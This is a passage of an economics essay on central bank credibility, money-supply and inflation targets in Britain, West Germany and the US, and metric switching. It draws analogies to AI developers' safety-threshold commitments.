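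Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* reaches the same result with a target instead of a penalty. The government sets the target below the inflation rate it wants, by the amount of the bias. In the worked model, it would announce a target of −2, and the central bank, still tempted to inflate, would deliver 0. The outcome is ideal, but the central bank misses its official target in every period, which would be awkward for a public that judges the bank by that target.

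In the companion article *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, Walsh (1995) noted that a contract based only on inflation gives the best result only if the central bank shares society's view of how to trade inflation against unemployment. The government must also be willing to enforce the contract, which is doubtful if it benefited from the surprise inflation. Walsh's answer, similar to Rogoff's, was that changing an institution is harder than changing a policy, especially when the government has to do it in public. He also thought a threat of dismissal could be credible if other qualified candidates were available, since a government that wants low inflation in future gains by replacing a central banker who gave in to the temptation to inflate.

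A rule with an escape clause addresses a different problem: nobody can foresee every situation when writing a rule. Rogoff reports that Flood and Isard (1989) and Lohmann (1992) proposed that a central bank follow its rule in normal times and set it aside after a shock above a certain size. In Lohmann's version, the government can override the central bank but incurs a penalty when it does, so it overrides only when the stakes are high.

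The cost of invoking the clause must be large enough to deter ordinary opportunism and small enough to allow action in an emergency. Suppose that in one period out of twenty an emergency raises b from 2 to 10, after people have formed their expectations. The government gains 2 by breaking the rule in an ordinary period and 50 in an emergency. If invoking the clause costs 10, the government will use it only in emergencies. Because people know an emergency may come, they expect average inflation of 0.5, which causes a loss of 1 in each ordinary period. The average loss is still only −0.8, compared with 0 under a strict rule of zero inflation and about 1.4 with no rule. But if emergencies raised b only to 4, the clause would do slightly worse than the strict rule, even if invoking it cost nothing. An escape clause is therefore worth having for rare and extreme events, but extending it to moderate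 inconvenience weakens the promise for little benefit.

Rogoff illustrates the danger of having no such clause with Friedman's proposal to write a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the American constitution. Friedman did not foresee how radically payment systems would change, and those changes made the demand for money extremely unstable. Any reasonable rule therefore has to allow its parameters to be changed, but, as Rogoff concedes, the power to change them restores the original temptation.

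### When outsiders cannot see the breach

The models so far assume that people can tell whether the central bank kept its promise. *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1984; journal version 1985) removes that assumption. In its model, the central bank has a private forecast of how much money people will want to hold. If they want to hold more, it can supply more without causing inflation. When the public sees money growing quickly, it cannot tell an honest response to higher demand from an attempt at surprise inflation. Asking the central bank for its forecast does not help, because one that wanted to cheat would report a forecast that justified the extra money. Later inflation figures do not help either, because an honest central bank with a bad forecast will produce the same figures as a dishonest one.

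Barro and Gordon suggested that people might withdraw their trust whenever inflation exceeded some critical value, whatever the reason. An honest central bank would then sometimes lose its reputation through bad luck, so very long punishments would no longer be harmless. Canzoneri also analysed a rule that requires a certain average rate of inflation over several periods. Averaging helps because honest errors tend to cancel out, while repeated cheating adds up.

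The worked model shows how much poor detection matters. Let d be the chance that a breach ends trust for good, and f the chance that honest conduct does so by mistake. The promise then holds if the discount factor is at least 1/(1 + d − 2f):

| Chance that a breach ends trust | Chance that honest conduct ends trust | Lowest discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.67 |
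| 10% | 0% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.77 |
| 50% | 25% | none below 1 |

In the formula, mistaken accusations weaken the incentive to be honest in two ways. They narrow the gap between how the public treats honest and dishonest institutions, and they shorten the expected life of a good reputation, so an institution has less to lose by cheating. If honest institutions lose the public's trust half as often as dishonest ones, no amount of patience will make an institution keep its promise. Better evidence can therefore do more than greater suspicion to keep institutions honest.

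An institution may not want outsiders to have better evidence. Cukierman and Meltzer (1986), in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, studied a policymaker whose desire to stimulate the economy rises and falls over time for political reasons. He knows his current priorities, but the public has to infer them from how fast the money supply grows. People quickly notice a change in his priorities if he controls the money supply precisely, but when his control is loose they cannot tell such a change from an accident, and he can save his surprises for the times when he most wants them. He may therefore choose less precise control than he could have. Vagueness can also reflect real uncertainty, so a vague policy is not always strategic, but this model gives outsiders a reason to ask who benefits from it.

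The choice of measure matters for the same reason. Walsh argued that a duty to explain policy contributes little to accountability unless the objective names a specific price index. He cited the Federal Reserve, which had made its performance harder to judge by announcing target ranges for several measures of money at once. He also showed that a central banker who can choose her own performance measure will choose inflation alone, however much society cares about unemployment. He concluded that an institution should not be the only one to choose the objectives it will be judged by. A central bank can still evade a target that names an index. New Zealand's had already redefined its inflation measure to stay within its target range.

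Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (2007) compared instruments of monetary policy by their tightness, or how closely they are linked to the inflation that people care about, and their transparency, or how easily the public can check them. Anyone can look up an exchange rate or an interest rate at any moment, while money growth is harder to monitor. The economists found that tightness is always valuable, but that transparency is valuable only when policymakers cannot commit themselves. A fully trusted institution could therefore use an obscure measure without harm, while one that has yet to earn trust can benefit from choosing a measure that outsiders can check, even if it is somewhat looser.

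Private information is also an argument for discretion, because a central bank may know something important that it cannot prove. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) asked how much discretion it should have. They found that it should have more when its private information matters more, and less when time inconsistency is more severe, with none in extreme cases. The best arrangement is a legal maximum on inflation, below which the central bank may do as it likes. No minimum is needed because the central bank always has a reason to exaggerate the case for more inflation, and never the case for less.

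### Whether central bankers are tempted at all

Bennett McCallum, a monetary economist, objected in 1995 that central bankers do not have to fall into this trap. A central banker who understands that surprises cannot succeed on average can stop attempting them, and people will learn to expect low inflation. McCallum added that a contract only moves the problem, since the government that has to enforce it faces the same temptation. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, similarly said that he and his colleagues had not been trying to push unemployment below its natural rate. If he is right, b is zero in the worked model and the central bank has no reason to inflate.

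Blinder's testimony is good evidence of what happened in one institution in the 1990s, and it counts against the model as an explanation of policy there. It is less clear that McCallum's argument removes the problem. In the worked model, a central banker who refrains gives up 2 in every period when people trust him. If he does so to protect future trust, he is relying on reputation, which works only if he is patient enough and people can see what he does. If he does so because he cares more about inflation than society does, he is Rogoff's appointee, and the government has to choose him and not interfere with his decisions. The temptation may also come from outside the central bank, since a finance ministry with large debts gains from surprise inflation.

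Sincerity is also hard to prove. A central banker who has privately decided to keep a promise of low inflation still faces a public that remembers others who broke the same promise. Until people are convinced, low inflation brings a loss, as in the table cell with a loss of 4. Walsh noted that in New Zealand expected inflation fell only after actual inflation had fallen, although other evidence he cited was more favourable to the reforms.

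The case for strict rules weakens if McCallum and Blinder are right about motives. Orphanides (1999) dropped the assumption that price stability and full employment conflict, allowed inflation to adjust slowly, and found that a rule could still be better than discretion, but only in certain circumstances. McCallum and Blinder's objection is therefore stronger against rules that sacrifice useful flexibility than against measures that make an institution's conduct easier to check, because such measures place little burden on an honest central banker and help her to be believed.

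### The same promise made by an AI developer

For a developer that promises to stop at a threshold, inflation corresponds to how far it continues past the threshold, and expected inflation to how far regulators, customers and the public think it will go. The value of a surprise, b, is what the developer gains by continuing while they still trust it to stop, such as revenue, a lead over rivals or freedom from stricter laws. Its discount factor is low if it believes the next year or two will settle the race, and reputation would not restrain it at all if the race had a known end. Because evaluation results are the developer's private information, outsiders who read that a threshold has not been met cannot easily tell a safe model from a switched metric. The chance of detection is therefore small, and careless accusations against honest developers make matters worse. A safety board more cautious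 than the shareholders would correspond to Rogoff's central banker, and a penalty tied to a named metric to Walsh's contract. OpenAI's provision for a rival's unsafe release is an escape clause whose trigger outsiders can at least partly observe. xAI's former limit on dishonest answers was transparent but probably not tight, while Anthropic's doubling condition is closer to the danger but much harder to check. If the result of Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe carries over, a developer should be free to add safeguards because of evidence it cannot publish, but not to relax them for that reason.

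## Money-supply targets in Britain and West Germany

Inflation responds to monetary policy only after a year or two, so the public must wait that long to see whether a central bank has kept a promise of low inflation. In the 1970s several central banks chose to target the growth of the money supply, which they could report on sooner. West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced its first target in December 1974, and the British government followed in 1976. Both often missed their targets, but the Bundesbank kept its reputation for controlling inflation. Britain changed the measure it targeted several times, and in 1987 it dropped the one on which it had built its policy.

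### What counts as money

A monetary aggregate is the total of the assets that statisticians have decided to count as money. Cash obviously belongs in it, and so does a current account, because its owner can spend the balance at once. A deposit that requires a week's notice is a harder case. Anthony Hotson joined the Bank of England as a junior economist in 1978, and the main British versions appear in an appendix to Hotson (2010), *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*:

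| Aggregate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| M0 | Cash, plus the banks' own balances at the Bank of England |
| M1 | Cash held by the public, plus private sterling deposits that can be withdrawn on demand |
| £M3 (sterling M3) | Cash held by the public, plus all sterling deposits of British residents at banks |
| M3 | £M3 plus British residents' foreign-currency deposits |
| PSL2 | Private holdings of cash, shorter bank deposits and money-market bills, plus most deposits at building societies (mortgage lenders) |

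There is no single correct definition of the money supply. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, then Governor of the Bank of England, conceded in a 1986 lecture, published by the Bank as *Financial change and broad money*, that any definition means "drawing an arbitrary dividing line across a virtual continuum of financial assets".

Central banks were interested in these totals because they were linked to spending. An aggregate's velocity is a year's national spending divided by the aggregate. If velocity is steady, a central bank that limits the aggregate also limits spending, and eventually prices. If velocity falls by 4% a year, as it did for British broad money after 1980, the aggregate can grow about 4% faster than spending without adding to inflation. Each aggregate has its own velocity, so two of them can give opposite signals in the same month.

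### Britain's changing targets

Denis Healey, the Labour Chancellor (finance minister), announced in July 1976 that M3 should grow by about 12% over the year. The pound was falling, and he later wrote that he published the target "largely to placate the financial markets". By December he was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, and the target had become 9–13% for £M3.

Britain chose £M3 as its measure partly because it was useful in arguments inside the government. The Bank of England's economists already knew that broad money was hard to predict, and they reported in an internal note of 1977 that they had found no simple equation for the demand for M3. Fforde (1982), a Bank adviser, explained in *Setting monetary objectives* that the case for a broad aggregate rested on accounting. The growth of £M3 equals government borrowing, minus the debt the government sells outside the banks,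 plus bank lending and flows from abroad. A limit on £M3 therefore restrained the government's budget, which a limit on M1 would not have done directly. When the Bank proposed a second target for M1 in 1977, a Treasury official objected that it would give the Bank "a much stronger say in interest rate policy".

The table shows the targets and results that Bernanke and Mishkin (1992) compiled in *Central Bank Behavior and the Strategy of Monetary Policy*:

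| Target period | £M3 range | £M3 outcome | Other aggregates |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1976–April 1977 | 9–13% | 8.0% | |
| April 1977–April 1978 | 9–13% | 15.1% | |
| April 1978–April 1979 | 8–12% | 11.4% | |
| October 1978–October 1979 | 8–12% | 13.7% | |
| June 1979–October 1980 | 7–11% | 17.2% | |
| February 1980–April 1981 | 7–11% | 19.4% | |
| February 1981–April 1982 | 6–10% | 12.8% | |
| February 1982–April 1983 | 8–12% | 11.2% | Same range: M1 12.4%, PSL2 11.6% |
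| February 1983–April 1984 | 7–11% | 9.5% | Same range: M1 14.0%, PSL2 12.6% |
| February 1984–April 1985 | 6–10% | 11.9% | M0: range 4–8%, outcome 5.4% |
| March 1985–March 1986 | 5–9%, suspended in October 1985 | 16.7% | M0: range 3–7%, outcome 3.4% |
| March 1986–March 1987 | 11–15%, suspended in October 1986 | 19.0% | M0: range 2–6%, outcome 4.4% |
| March 1987–March 1988 | none | | M0: range 2–6%, outcome 5.6% |
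| March 1988–March 1989 | none | | M0: range 1–5%, outcome 6.1% |
| March 1989–March 1990 | none | | M0: range 1–5%, outcome 6.3% |
| March 1990–March 1991 | none | | M0: range 1–5%, outcome 2.6% |

The Conservatives won the election of May 1979 and made a much bolder promise about £M3 growth. The UK government's *Medium-Term Financial Strategy*, published in March 1980, set a target range of 7–11% for the first year and planned to reduce growth to about 6% by 1983–84.

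The plan was in trouble within months. The government had abolished controls on moving money abroad in October 1979, so banks could easily evade the "corset", which penalised them if their interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, by doing the same business offshore. When the government ended the corset in the summer of 1980, the business returned to British banks and £M3 surged. It grew by 19.4% over the target period, while the recession, rising unemployment and a very strong pound were all signs that policy was already tight.

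The government relied on those other signs and cut the Bank's lending rate from 17% to 16% in July 1980, to 14% in November and to 12% in March 1981, although £M3 remained far above its target range. Gordon Richardson, then the Bank's Governor, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer that shows a warm day when there is frost on the trees, which leads its owner to conclude that it is broken.

He was probably right, but the Bank's presentation of the figures did not help. Its *Quarterly Bulletin* regularly printed a chart of money growth against the target range. The government had set that range for £M3, but the March 1980 chart showed £M3 as a dotted line, running above a bold line for M1, which was inside the range. Hotson reports that the official explanation was a graphical error. The next two issues had no such chart. In December £M3 was back in bold, with three other aggregates in a panel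 below. The bold line for M1 may well have been a mistake, but the missing charts are harder to explain that way, since they would have shown the overshoot at its most embarrassing.

Geoffrey Howe, the Chancellor, also set the next target without correcting for the overshoot. In March 1981 he kept £M3 as his yardstick and blamed "special factors" for its growth, as Hansard's *HC Deb 10 March 1981 vol 1000 cc762-3* (1981) records. He measured the new range of 6–10% from the level that £M3 had actually reached, a change of baseline that economists call base drift. Two years of growth at the midpoints of the 1980 and 1981 ranges would have raised £M3 by about 18%. At the rates in the table, it rose by about 35%, yet the official excess over the top of the range in the second year was only 2.8 points.

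In 1982 Howe set a single target range for three monetary aggregates, M1, £M3 and PSL2, and made it higher than his earlier plan had indicated. Two of the three finished inside it. Bernanke and Mishkin observe that America's Federal Reserve could usually claim to be hitting at least one of its several targets.

Howe's successor, Nigel Lawson, replaced M1 and PSL2 with M0 in March 1984 and kept £M3. When £M3 overshot again, he suspended its target in October 1985. He said in Hansard that bringing £M3 back into range would require a tightening that other indicators did not justify. He then set a much higher range of 11–15%, missed that too, and in 1987 set no target for broad money.

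### Sound reasons and convenient ones

The case for abandoning £M3 was strong. From the end of the war until 1979, apart from a sharp interruption in the early 1970s, broad money had grown more slowly than national spending. After 1980 it grew faster than spending, mainly because banking had changed. Banks entered the mortgage market and competed for savings by paying interest. In 1980, 71% of deposits at the big London banks were in accounts that paid no interest or required seven days' notice, but by 1985 only 41% were. Household debt rose from about 40% of income to almost 70%, and households built up savings at the same time. Money held as savings is much less likely to raise prices than money about to be spent, so the old target ranges were no longer a useful guide to inflation.

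Leigh-Pemberton explained all this in his lecture but admitted that he could not measure how much of the growth was harmless. This left room for abuse, because officials could attribute any overshoot to financial change, much as an AI developer can attribute any high score to saturation.

The timing of the changes also invited suspicion. Hotson notes drily that the two aggregates Lawson removed in 1984 "happened to be over-shooting", while the one he kept was in range. Lawson gave Parliament a milder account, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 13 March 1984 vol 56 cc289-90* (1984). He said that M1 was at the top of its range and PSL2 a little above, and that all three aggregates had grown comfortably within the range since the summer. He was describing the year to February, while the table, which runs to April, shows M1 and PSL2 well outside the range.

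Still, Lawson gave the results for all three aggregates before dropping two, and argued openly that policy had to adapt as the significance of different measures changed. This meets most of the requirements for a declared revision. A stricter revision would have kept reporting M1 and PSL2 against the old range for a year or two, so that outsiders could see whether either aggregate missed it.

M0 was a convenient replacement because it consists mostly of cash, and people hold more cash when they spend more. Fforde had mocked targeting something similar, since it would mean steering the whole economy to control the number of banknotes. But M0 was later useful as a warning of inflation. In 1987 and 1988 the government held down the pound's exchange rate against the German mark, M0 grew faster and overshot its range, and inflation then rose sharply.

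The two good years for £M3, from 1982 to 1984, are also less impressive than they look. The government had raised the target range for the first year. In both years, it relied on "overfunding", selling more debt to the public than it needed to borrow. Buyers paid from their bank deposits, which reduced £M3, and the Bank of England then used the money to buy short-term company debt. Companies still got their credit, but less of it showed up in £M3. Lawson ended the practice in 1985, and £M3 grew by 16.7% in that target year.

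### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described part of this problem in 1975, before Britain had published any target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart coined it at a conference in Sydney, and in the account reprinted in *Goodhart's Law* (2018) he calls it a humorous, throwaway line. He had expected the upheavals of 1973 and 1974 to weaken the statistical relationships that central banks relied on, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates they had chosen as targets.

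Goodhart's original point was about forecasting, and was narrower than the law people now apply to almost any measure. An economist who studies how M3 moved with spending in the 1960s learns how banks and their customers behaved when nobody was trying to restrict M3. Once the authorities restrict it, banks have a reason to do the same business in forms that M3 does not include, and the old relationship no longer holds. Banks responded this way to the corset, and the government did something similar through overfunding.

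Goodhart's law does not fully explain what happened to £M3. Banks would have entered the mortgage market after deregulation even if the government had never set a money target, and velocity would have changed as a result. Goodhart did not treat the law as an argument against targets. Hotson remembers him as the only senior Bank official who consistently questioned the preference for discretion, because he thought politicians would always find a reason to delay raising interest rates and that a published target might counteract this.

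### The Bundesbank's formula and its misses

The Bundesbank first announced a growth rate of 8% for 1975. It wanted to relax policy in a weak economy without suggesting to trade unions that it would tolerate inflation. Its chosen aggregate, the central bank money stock, counted cash in full and each kind of bank deposit at the small fraction that banks had to keep in reserve in January 1974.

A study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, *German Monetary Targeting* (1997), describes how the Bundesbank derived each year's target:

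money growth = growth of productive capacity + acceptable inflation − trend change in velocity

If capacity is growing by 2.5% a year, acceptable inflation is 2% and velocity is falling by 0.5%, the target is 5%. Critics of a target could see which of the three numbers they disagreed with. The Bundesbank used the economy's capacity rather than a forecast of actual output, so it could not justify faster money growth by pointing to a coming recession. Until 1984 it set the inflation term, which it called "unavoidable" price increases, below the current inflation rate, and from 1985 it assumed 2%.

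The formula did not make the targets easy to hit. By the mid-1990s the Bundesbank had missed 10 out of 19, according to The Independent. It explained the misses in its monthly and annual reports, although no law required it to give a formal account of its policy:

| Year | What happened | The Bundesbank's explanation or response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Overshoot | The mark was strong and the economy weak, so the target could not "be given priority" |
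| 1981 | Undershoot of a 4–7% range | Cash was flowing back from abroad; inflation was falling, so it did not stimulate money growth |
| 1986 and 1987 | Overshoots, with growth of 7.7% and 8% | Low interest rates and a strong mark had increased demand for cash; it changed aggregate in 1988 |
| 1991 | Growth of 5.2%, inside the original range but above the revised one | It had lowered the range in mid-year |
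| 1992 | Large overshoot | It raised interest rates to show that it took the overshoot seriously |

The Bundesbank's change of aggregate in 1988 resembles Lawson's in 1984. After two years of overshooting its target, it replaced central bank money with M3, which counts deposits in full and had grown more slowly. It had not changed aggregate in 1981, when central bank money grew too slowly. The New York study suggests that repeated overshoots might have led the public to think the Bundesbank had become more tolerant of inflation. A sceptic could call the change metric switching, since this reason for it concerns presentation.

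The charge is weaker because M3 growth had also exceeded the target range in 1986 and 1987, so the new measure would not have turned those misses into successes. In 1988, the first year with an M3 target, M3 growth exceeded the 3–6% range by a percentage point. The Bundesbank also kept the rest of its framework, including the assumption of 2% inflation.

In 1991 the Bundesbank revised its money-supply target in a way that made its own record look worse. After German unification it had set a target range of 4–6% for M3 growth in the whole country. At its regular mid-year review it decided that eastern Germany's productive capacity had fallen more than expected, and that easterners were moving savings out of M3 faster. It therefore lowered the range to 3–5%, the first time it had changed a target at such a review. M3 grew by 5.2%, which was near the middle of the original range but just above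 the revised one.

The Bundesbank's openness had limits. It published no forecasts, so nobody could judge its forecasting, and the New York study notes that its explanations after the event allowed it to blame others for the economy's short-term performance. In the early 1990s the Bundesbank itself assigned the blame, largely correctly, to the government's spending and the unions' wage claims.

### What the Bundesbank was really targeting

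A central bank that misses half its money-supply targets but still controls inflation may not be basing its policy on the money supply at all. Bernanke and Mihov (1997) tested this in *What Does the Bundesbank Target?* by examining whether German monetary policy responded to changes in expected money growth when the inflation forecast stayed the same. It responded very little, and they concluded that the Bundesbank was much better described as targeting inflation than money growth.

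The test leaves open one role for money, as a predictor of inflation. If the Bundesbank raised interest rates because faster money growth led it to expect more inflation, the statistical method would attribute the response to inflation. But the finding is hard to reconcile with how the Bundesbank described its policy. As late as August 1997, its *Review of the monetary target* (1997) reaffirmed M3 as the "central reference point" for German policy.

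The Bundesbank, the institution most admired for keeping to its measure, apparently acted on a different one. This did the public little harm, because the bank published the inflation assumption in its formula each year and people could compare it with the price index. But if an AI developer published a test score as its threshold and actually relied on the judgment of senior staff, outsiders would have no equivalent of the price index to check that judgment against.

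### Whether keeping one measure created the credibility

Bernanke and Mishkin lean somewhat towards the view that the Bundesbank earned its credibility by keeping its measure and that Britain lost its own by switching. Comparing six countries, they found that the central banks with low inflation tended to avoid multiple targets, base drift and irregular changes, and to reverse their overshoots later. They offered this as a hypothesis for further testing, since six case studies cannot separate one cause from another.

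The Bundesbank was already far more credible than other central banks before it had a money target, so money targets cannot have created that reputation. According to the New York study, the Bundesbank's greater credibility was part of the reason the system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s.

The Bundesbank was also independent. The law required it to advise and inform the government, but the government could not set its interest rates. In Britain, ministers made the final decision, and Howe recalled that Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher almost always argued against raising rates. German voters, many of whom remembered losing their savings in the hyperinflation of 1923 or the currency reform of 1948, were unusually willing to support an institution that put stable prices first. Either advantage could have made the Bundesbank credible even if it had used a different measure,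 or several. AI developers are closer to the British position, because the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed usually answer to the people who would be worse off if it had.

From 1975 to 1982, Canada set targets for a single aggregate, M1, and lowered the target range in steps. Bernanke and Mishkin's figures show M1 inside or below its range every time. Inflation rose again anyway, and the Bank of Canada withdrew the target. Keeping the same measure and never exceeding its target range did little good once M1 had stopped tracking inflation.

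British inflation also fell despite the switching. It peaked at 22% in May 1980, was below 10% by April 1982 and around 3% in October 1986. Fforde argued in 1982 that missed targets mattered much less than the government's refusal to stimulate the economy in a deep recession. He had helped run the policy, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but the figures support him. Inflation fell in other countries as well, and cheaper commodities helped, so the policy does not explain the whole fall.

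However, low inflation does not prove credibility, because people could see that prices were rising more slowly in 1986 without feeling sure that this would last. Inflation did rise again after 1987. In October 1990 Britain tied the pound to other European currencies in a system dominated by the German mark. A government whose own promises were fully trusted would have had less reason to do so. German long-term interest rates, by contrast, began to fall in early 1991, before inflation had peaked, evidently because investors expected the Bundesbank to bring it down.

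Comparisons within each country come closer to showing how much a government or central bank's handling of its target mattered. The Bundesbank changed its aggregate in 1988 without causing much concern, which suggests that it could make the change because it was already credible, and that its credibility depended less on keeping the same aggregate. In Britain, Hotson thinks that financial markets tolerated Healey's misses if he had acted firmly or had a good explanation. Once the 1980 strategy had promised several years of falling monetary growth, the monthly figures became a subject of political dispute. The institutions were much the same before and after 1979, but the later government had promised more than it could deliver and left itself less room to explain its misses.

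The Bundesbank's frequent misses also drew growing criticism, according to *Monetaristische Ziele?*, a study of the bank's internal debates. But the Bundesbank set one target a year and changed its aggregate only once, so critics could count the misses. *The Independent* reported ten in nineteen attempts. Britain's record depends on which aggregate one counts. By Bernanke and Mishkin's figures, the government missed nine of its twelve ranges for £M3, but only two of the first seven for M0.

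## How central banks choose and change their inflation index

Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, after its money targets and then a fixed exchange rate had failed. Most central banks in rich countries now have an inflation target, so they no longer have to worry that the measure they target will stop tracking inflation. But inflation has no single correct definition. Statisticians publish several price indices, whose inflation rates can differ by a percentage point or more, and a central bank that missed its target on one index may well have done better on another.

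### What makes a good target index

Money and Banking's *How Should the Fed Measure Inflation?* says the public needs a target index that is simple, familiar and broad, so that people can compare it with what they pay and prices outside it cannot rise unnoticed. The index should appear quickly and seldom be revised, because nobody can grade a central bank against a number whose past values keep changing. It also helps if someone other than the central bank produces the index.

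The consumer price index (CPI) does well on all these counts, and nearly every central bank with an inflation target uses some version of it. The main exception is America's Federal Reserve, which targets the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). This index covers more, including health care that employers and the government pay for, but few Americans have heard of it, and the statistics agency revises it. *The Fed's Preferred Inflation Gauge Is About To Change* (Sherman, 2026) reported that the agency was preparing revisions that could lower some inflation readings. Such revisions can improve the Fed's past record without the Fed doing anything.

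A longer-running dispute is about which prices to count. Headline inflation includes everything in the index, while core inflation usually leaves out food and energy, whose prices are volatile. Interest rates take time to affect inflation, so a central bank that raised them in response to a brief jump in the oil price would be acting too late. Money and Banking tested how closely three-month averages of American inflation followed the longer trend between 1995 and 2024. Headline inflation typically missed the trend by more than 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.76 for core inflation.

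That makes core inflation a better guide for setting interest rates, but not necessarily a better public target. People see fuel and grocery prices most often, so a central bank that leaves them out of its target will find it hard to persuade the public that inflation is under control. Core inflation also has a technical weakness, because using it means assuming that food and energy prices never contain information about the trend and that all other prices always do.

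### One month of prices, four inflation rates

To calculate a trimmed mean, statisticians sort all the items by how much their prices changed, discard a set share of spending at each end, and average the rest, so the list of excluded items isn't fixed. In February 2026, according to Brookings' *What are trimmed mean and median inflation rates?*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas discarded telephone equipment, whose price was falling at an annual rate of 51%, and moving and storage services, whose price was rising at 385%.

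An invented month shows how much the choice can matter. The price changes are annual rates, and the central bank's target is 2%:

| Item | Share of spending | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and phones | 10% | −6% |
| Clothing | 10% | 0% |
| Health care | 20% | 1% |
| Rent | 20% | 2% |
| Restaurants | 10% | 3% |
| Groceries | 10% | 4% |
| Cars | 10% | 9% |
| Fuel | 10% | 15% |

Headline inflation, the average price change weighted by spending, is 3.1%. Core inflation, which excludes groceries and fuel, is 1.5% because the falling price of computers still counts. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest price changes, a fifth of spending from each end, leaves health care, rent, restaurants and groceries, and comes to 2.2%. If the statisticians drop 30% from the top, groceries are also excluded and the result is 1.8%. Inflation is therefore above the central bank's target on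 the headline measure and the first trimmed mean, and below it on the other two measures. The two trimmed means fall on opposite sides of the target only because the statisticians dropped different shares of spending from the top.

If a tariff had raised the price of cars by 19% instead of 9%, core inflation would have been 2.75%, well above the target. Both trimmed means would have stayed the same, since they exclude cars either way.

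The Dallas Fed trims price changes unevenly, removing 24% from the bottom and 31% from the top. In the past, the largest price falls were further from the average than the largest rises, so an even trim would have overstated inflation. The uneven trim corrects for this only while that pattern lasts.

### Who changed the measure, and when

Central banks and governments have changed their inflation measures in quite different circumstances:

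| Change | Who decided | Inflation at the time | Numerical goal | Old series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1990: first target, with listed exclusions | Finance minister and central bank governor | About 7% | New range of 0–2% | Full CPI stayed public |
| United States, 2000: emphasis moves from CPI to PCE | Federal Reserve | No public target to miss | None published | CPI stayed public |
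| Britain, 2003: RPIX to CPI | Chancellor | 0.2 points above the old target | Cut from 2.5% to 2% | RPIX stayed public |
| United States, 2012: formal PCE target | Federal Reserve | About 2.5% | 2%, first published | CPI stayed public |
| Sweden, 2017: CPI to CPIF | Central bank | Slightly above 2% on both | Stayed at 2% | CPI stayed public |
| United States, 2020: target becomes an average | Federal Reserve | About 1% | Stayed at 2% | Same index |
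| United States, 2025: average dropped | Federal Reserve | About 2.6% | Stayed at 2% | Same index |

Each time a central bank changed its index, the old one continued to be published, mainly because statistics offices produced it and other people needed it. This protects considerably against metric switching, because anyone can still check the central bank against the index it dropped. When an AI developer retires an evaluation, usually no more results are produced, because nobody else has the test, the unreleased model and a reason to keep running it.

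### Britain's change of index in 2003

Until December 2003 the Bank of England had to aim for 2.5% inflation on RPIX, the retail prices index excluding mortgage interest. Gordon Brown, the Chancellor, then changed the target to 2% on the consumer prices index (CPI). The law gave this decision to the Chancellor, not the Bank, so the Bank did not choose the measure it was judged by. A government that borrows heavily may still prefer a lenient measure.

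Brown gave six months' notice of the new target. Hansard (2003) records that he told Parliament on 9 June and again on 10 July that he intended to change the target, subject to confirmation later in the year. The new target took effect on 10 December, the day he confirmed it.

The Bank of England's *The New Inflation Target*, written by the Treasury, explains the half-point reduction. The CPI combines prices with a different formula from RPIX. If one shop raises the price of a loaf by 20% and another leaves it unchanged, RPIX uses the ordinary average, an increase of 10%. The CPI uses a geometric mean, which gives 9.5% and allows for customers who switch to the cheaper shop. Over a whole basket, this formula had lowered measured inflation by about half a point since 1997. The CPI also left out several housing costs, which had widened the gap by about another half point on average because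 house prices were booming.

In October 2003, RPIX inflation was 2.7% and CPI inflation was 1.4%, a gap of 1.3 points. Inflation was 0.2 points above the old target but 0.6 points below the new one. Because Brown had lowered the target by only 0.5 points, much less than the gap between the measures, the same economy now appeared to need lower interest rates. According to The Independent's *New inflation target could halt interest rate increases*, some analysts expected that.

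The Treasury argued in its defence that the Bank should look two years ahead because interest rates work slowly. It forecast that the gap between RPIX and CPI inflation would shrink to half a point by then as the housing boom faded. The forecast was convenient, but specific enough for outsiders to test, and the gap shrank more than predicted. In October 2005 RPIX inflation was 2.4% and CPI inflation was 2.3%, so a 2% CPI target was by then stricter than a 2.5% RPIX target.

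The Bank also kept raising interest rates. Its main rate was 3.75% when the target changed and had reached 4.75% by the following August. Policy did not become obviously looser, but the change may still have had an effect, because the Bank might have raised rates further under the old target.

In June 2003 Michael Howard, the opposition's finance spokesman, asked when, since January 2000, inflation would have strayed more than a point from the new target, far enough to require a public letter from the Bank's Governor. The minister replied that RPIX inflation had never strayed that far from its target since 1997 (Hansard, 2003). But CPI inflation averaged only 0.8% in 2000, so the Bank would have repeatedly missed the new target by more than a point. Howard could ask the question because the statistics office had published both measures side by side since February 1999.

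Those years of overlap also made it possible to convert the old goal into the new one. A developer that replaces a saturated test also needs to convert its threshold, since 60% on a harder test may represent more capability than 80% on the old one. It can estimate the conversion only if it has run both tests on several models before the switch.

Brown kept pensions, benefits and inflation-linked government bonds on the older retail prices index instead of moving them to the new one. This avoided the suspicion that he wanted a lower inflation figure so that he could pay pensioners and bondholders less.

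### The Federal Reserve's number and its index

The Fed chose a figure for its inflation goal long before it chose an index. In July 1996 its rate-setting committee discussed in private what price stability meant. As Money and Banking recounts, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, thought the right figure was zero if inflation was properly measured. Janet Yellen, then a member of the Fed's board, proposed 2%, imperfectly measured. The committee agreed on 2% without deciding which index it applied to, although members knew that the CPI ran about half a point above the PCE index.

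In February 2000 the Fed began to feature PCE inflation instead of CPI inflation in its reports to Congress. The Fed did not publish its 2% target until 2012, so the public had no target to compare with either index and could not have detected this as metric switching. But a member who had understood the 1996 figure as 2% on the CPI now had a goal about half a point easier.

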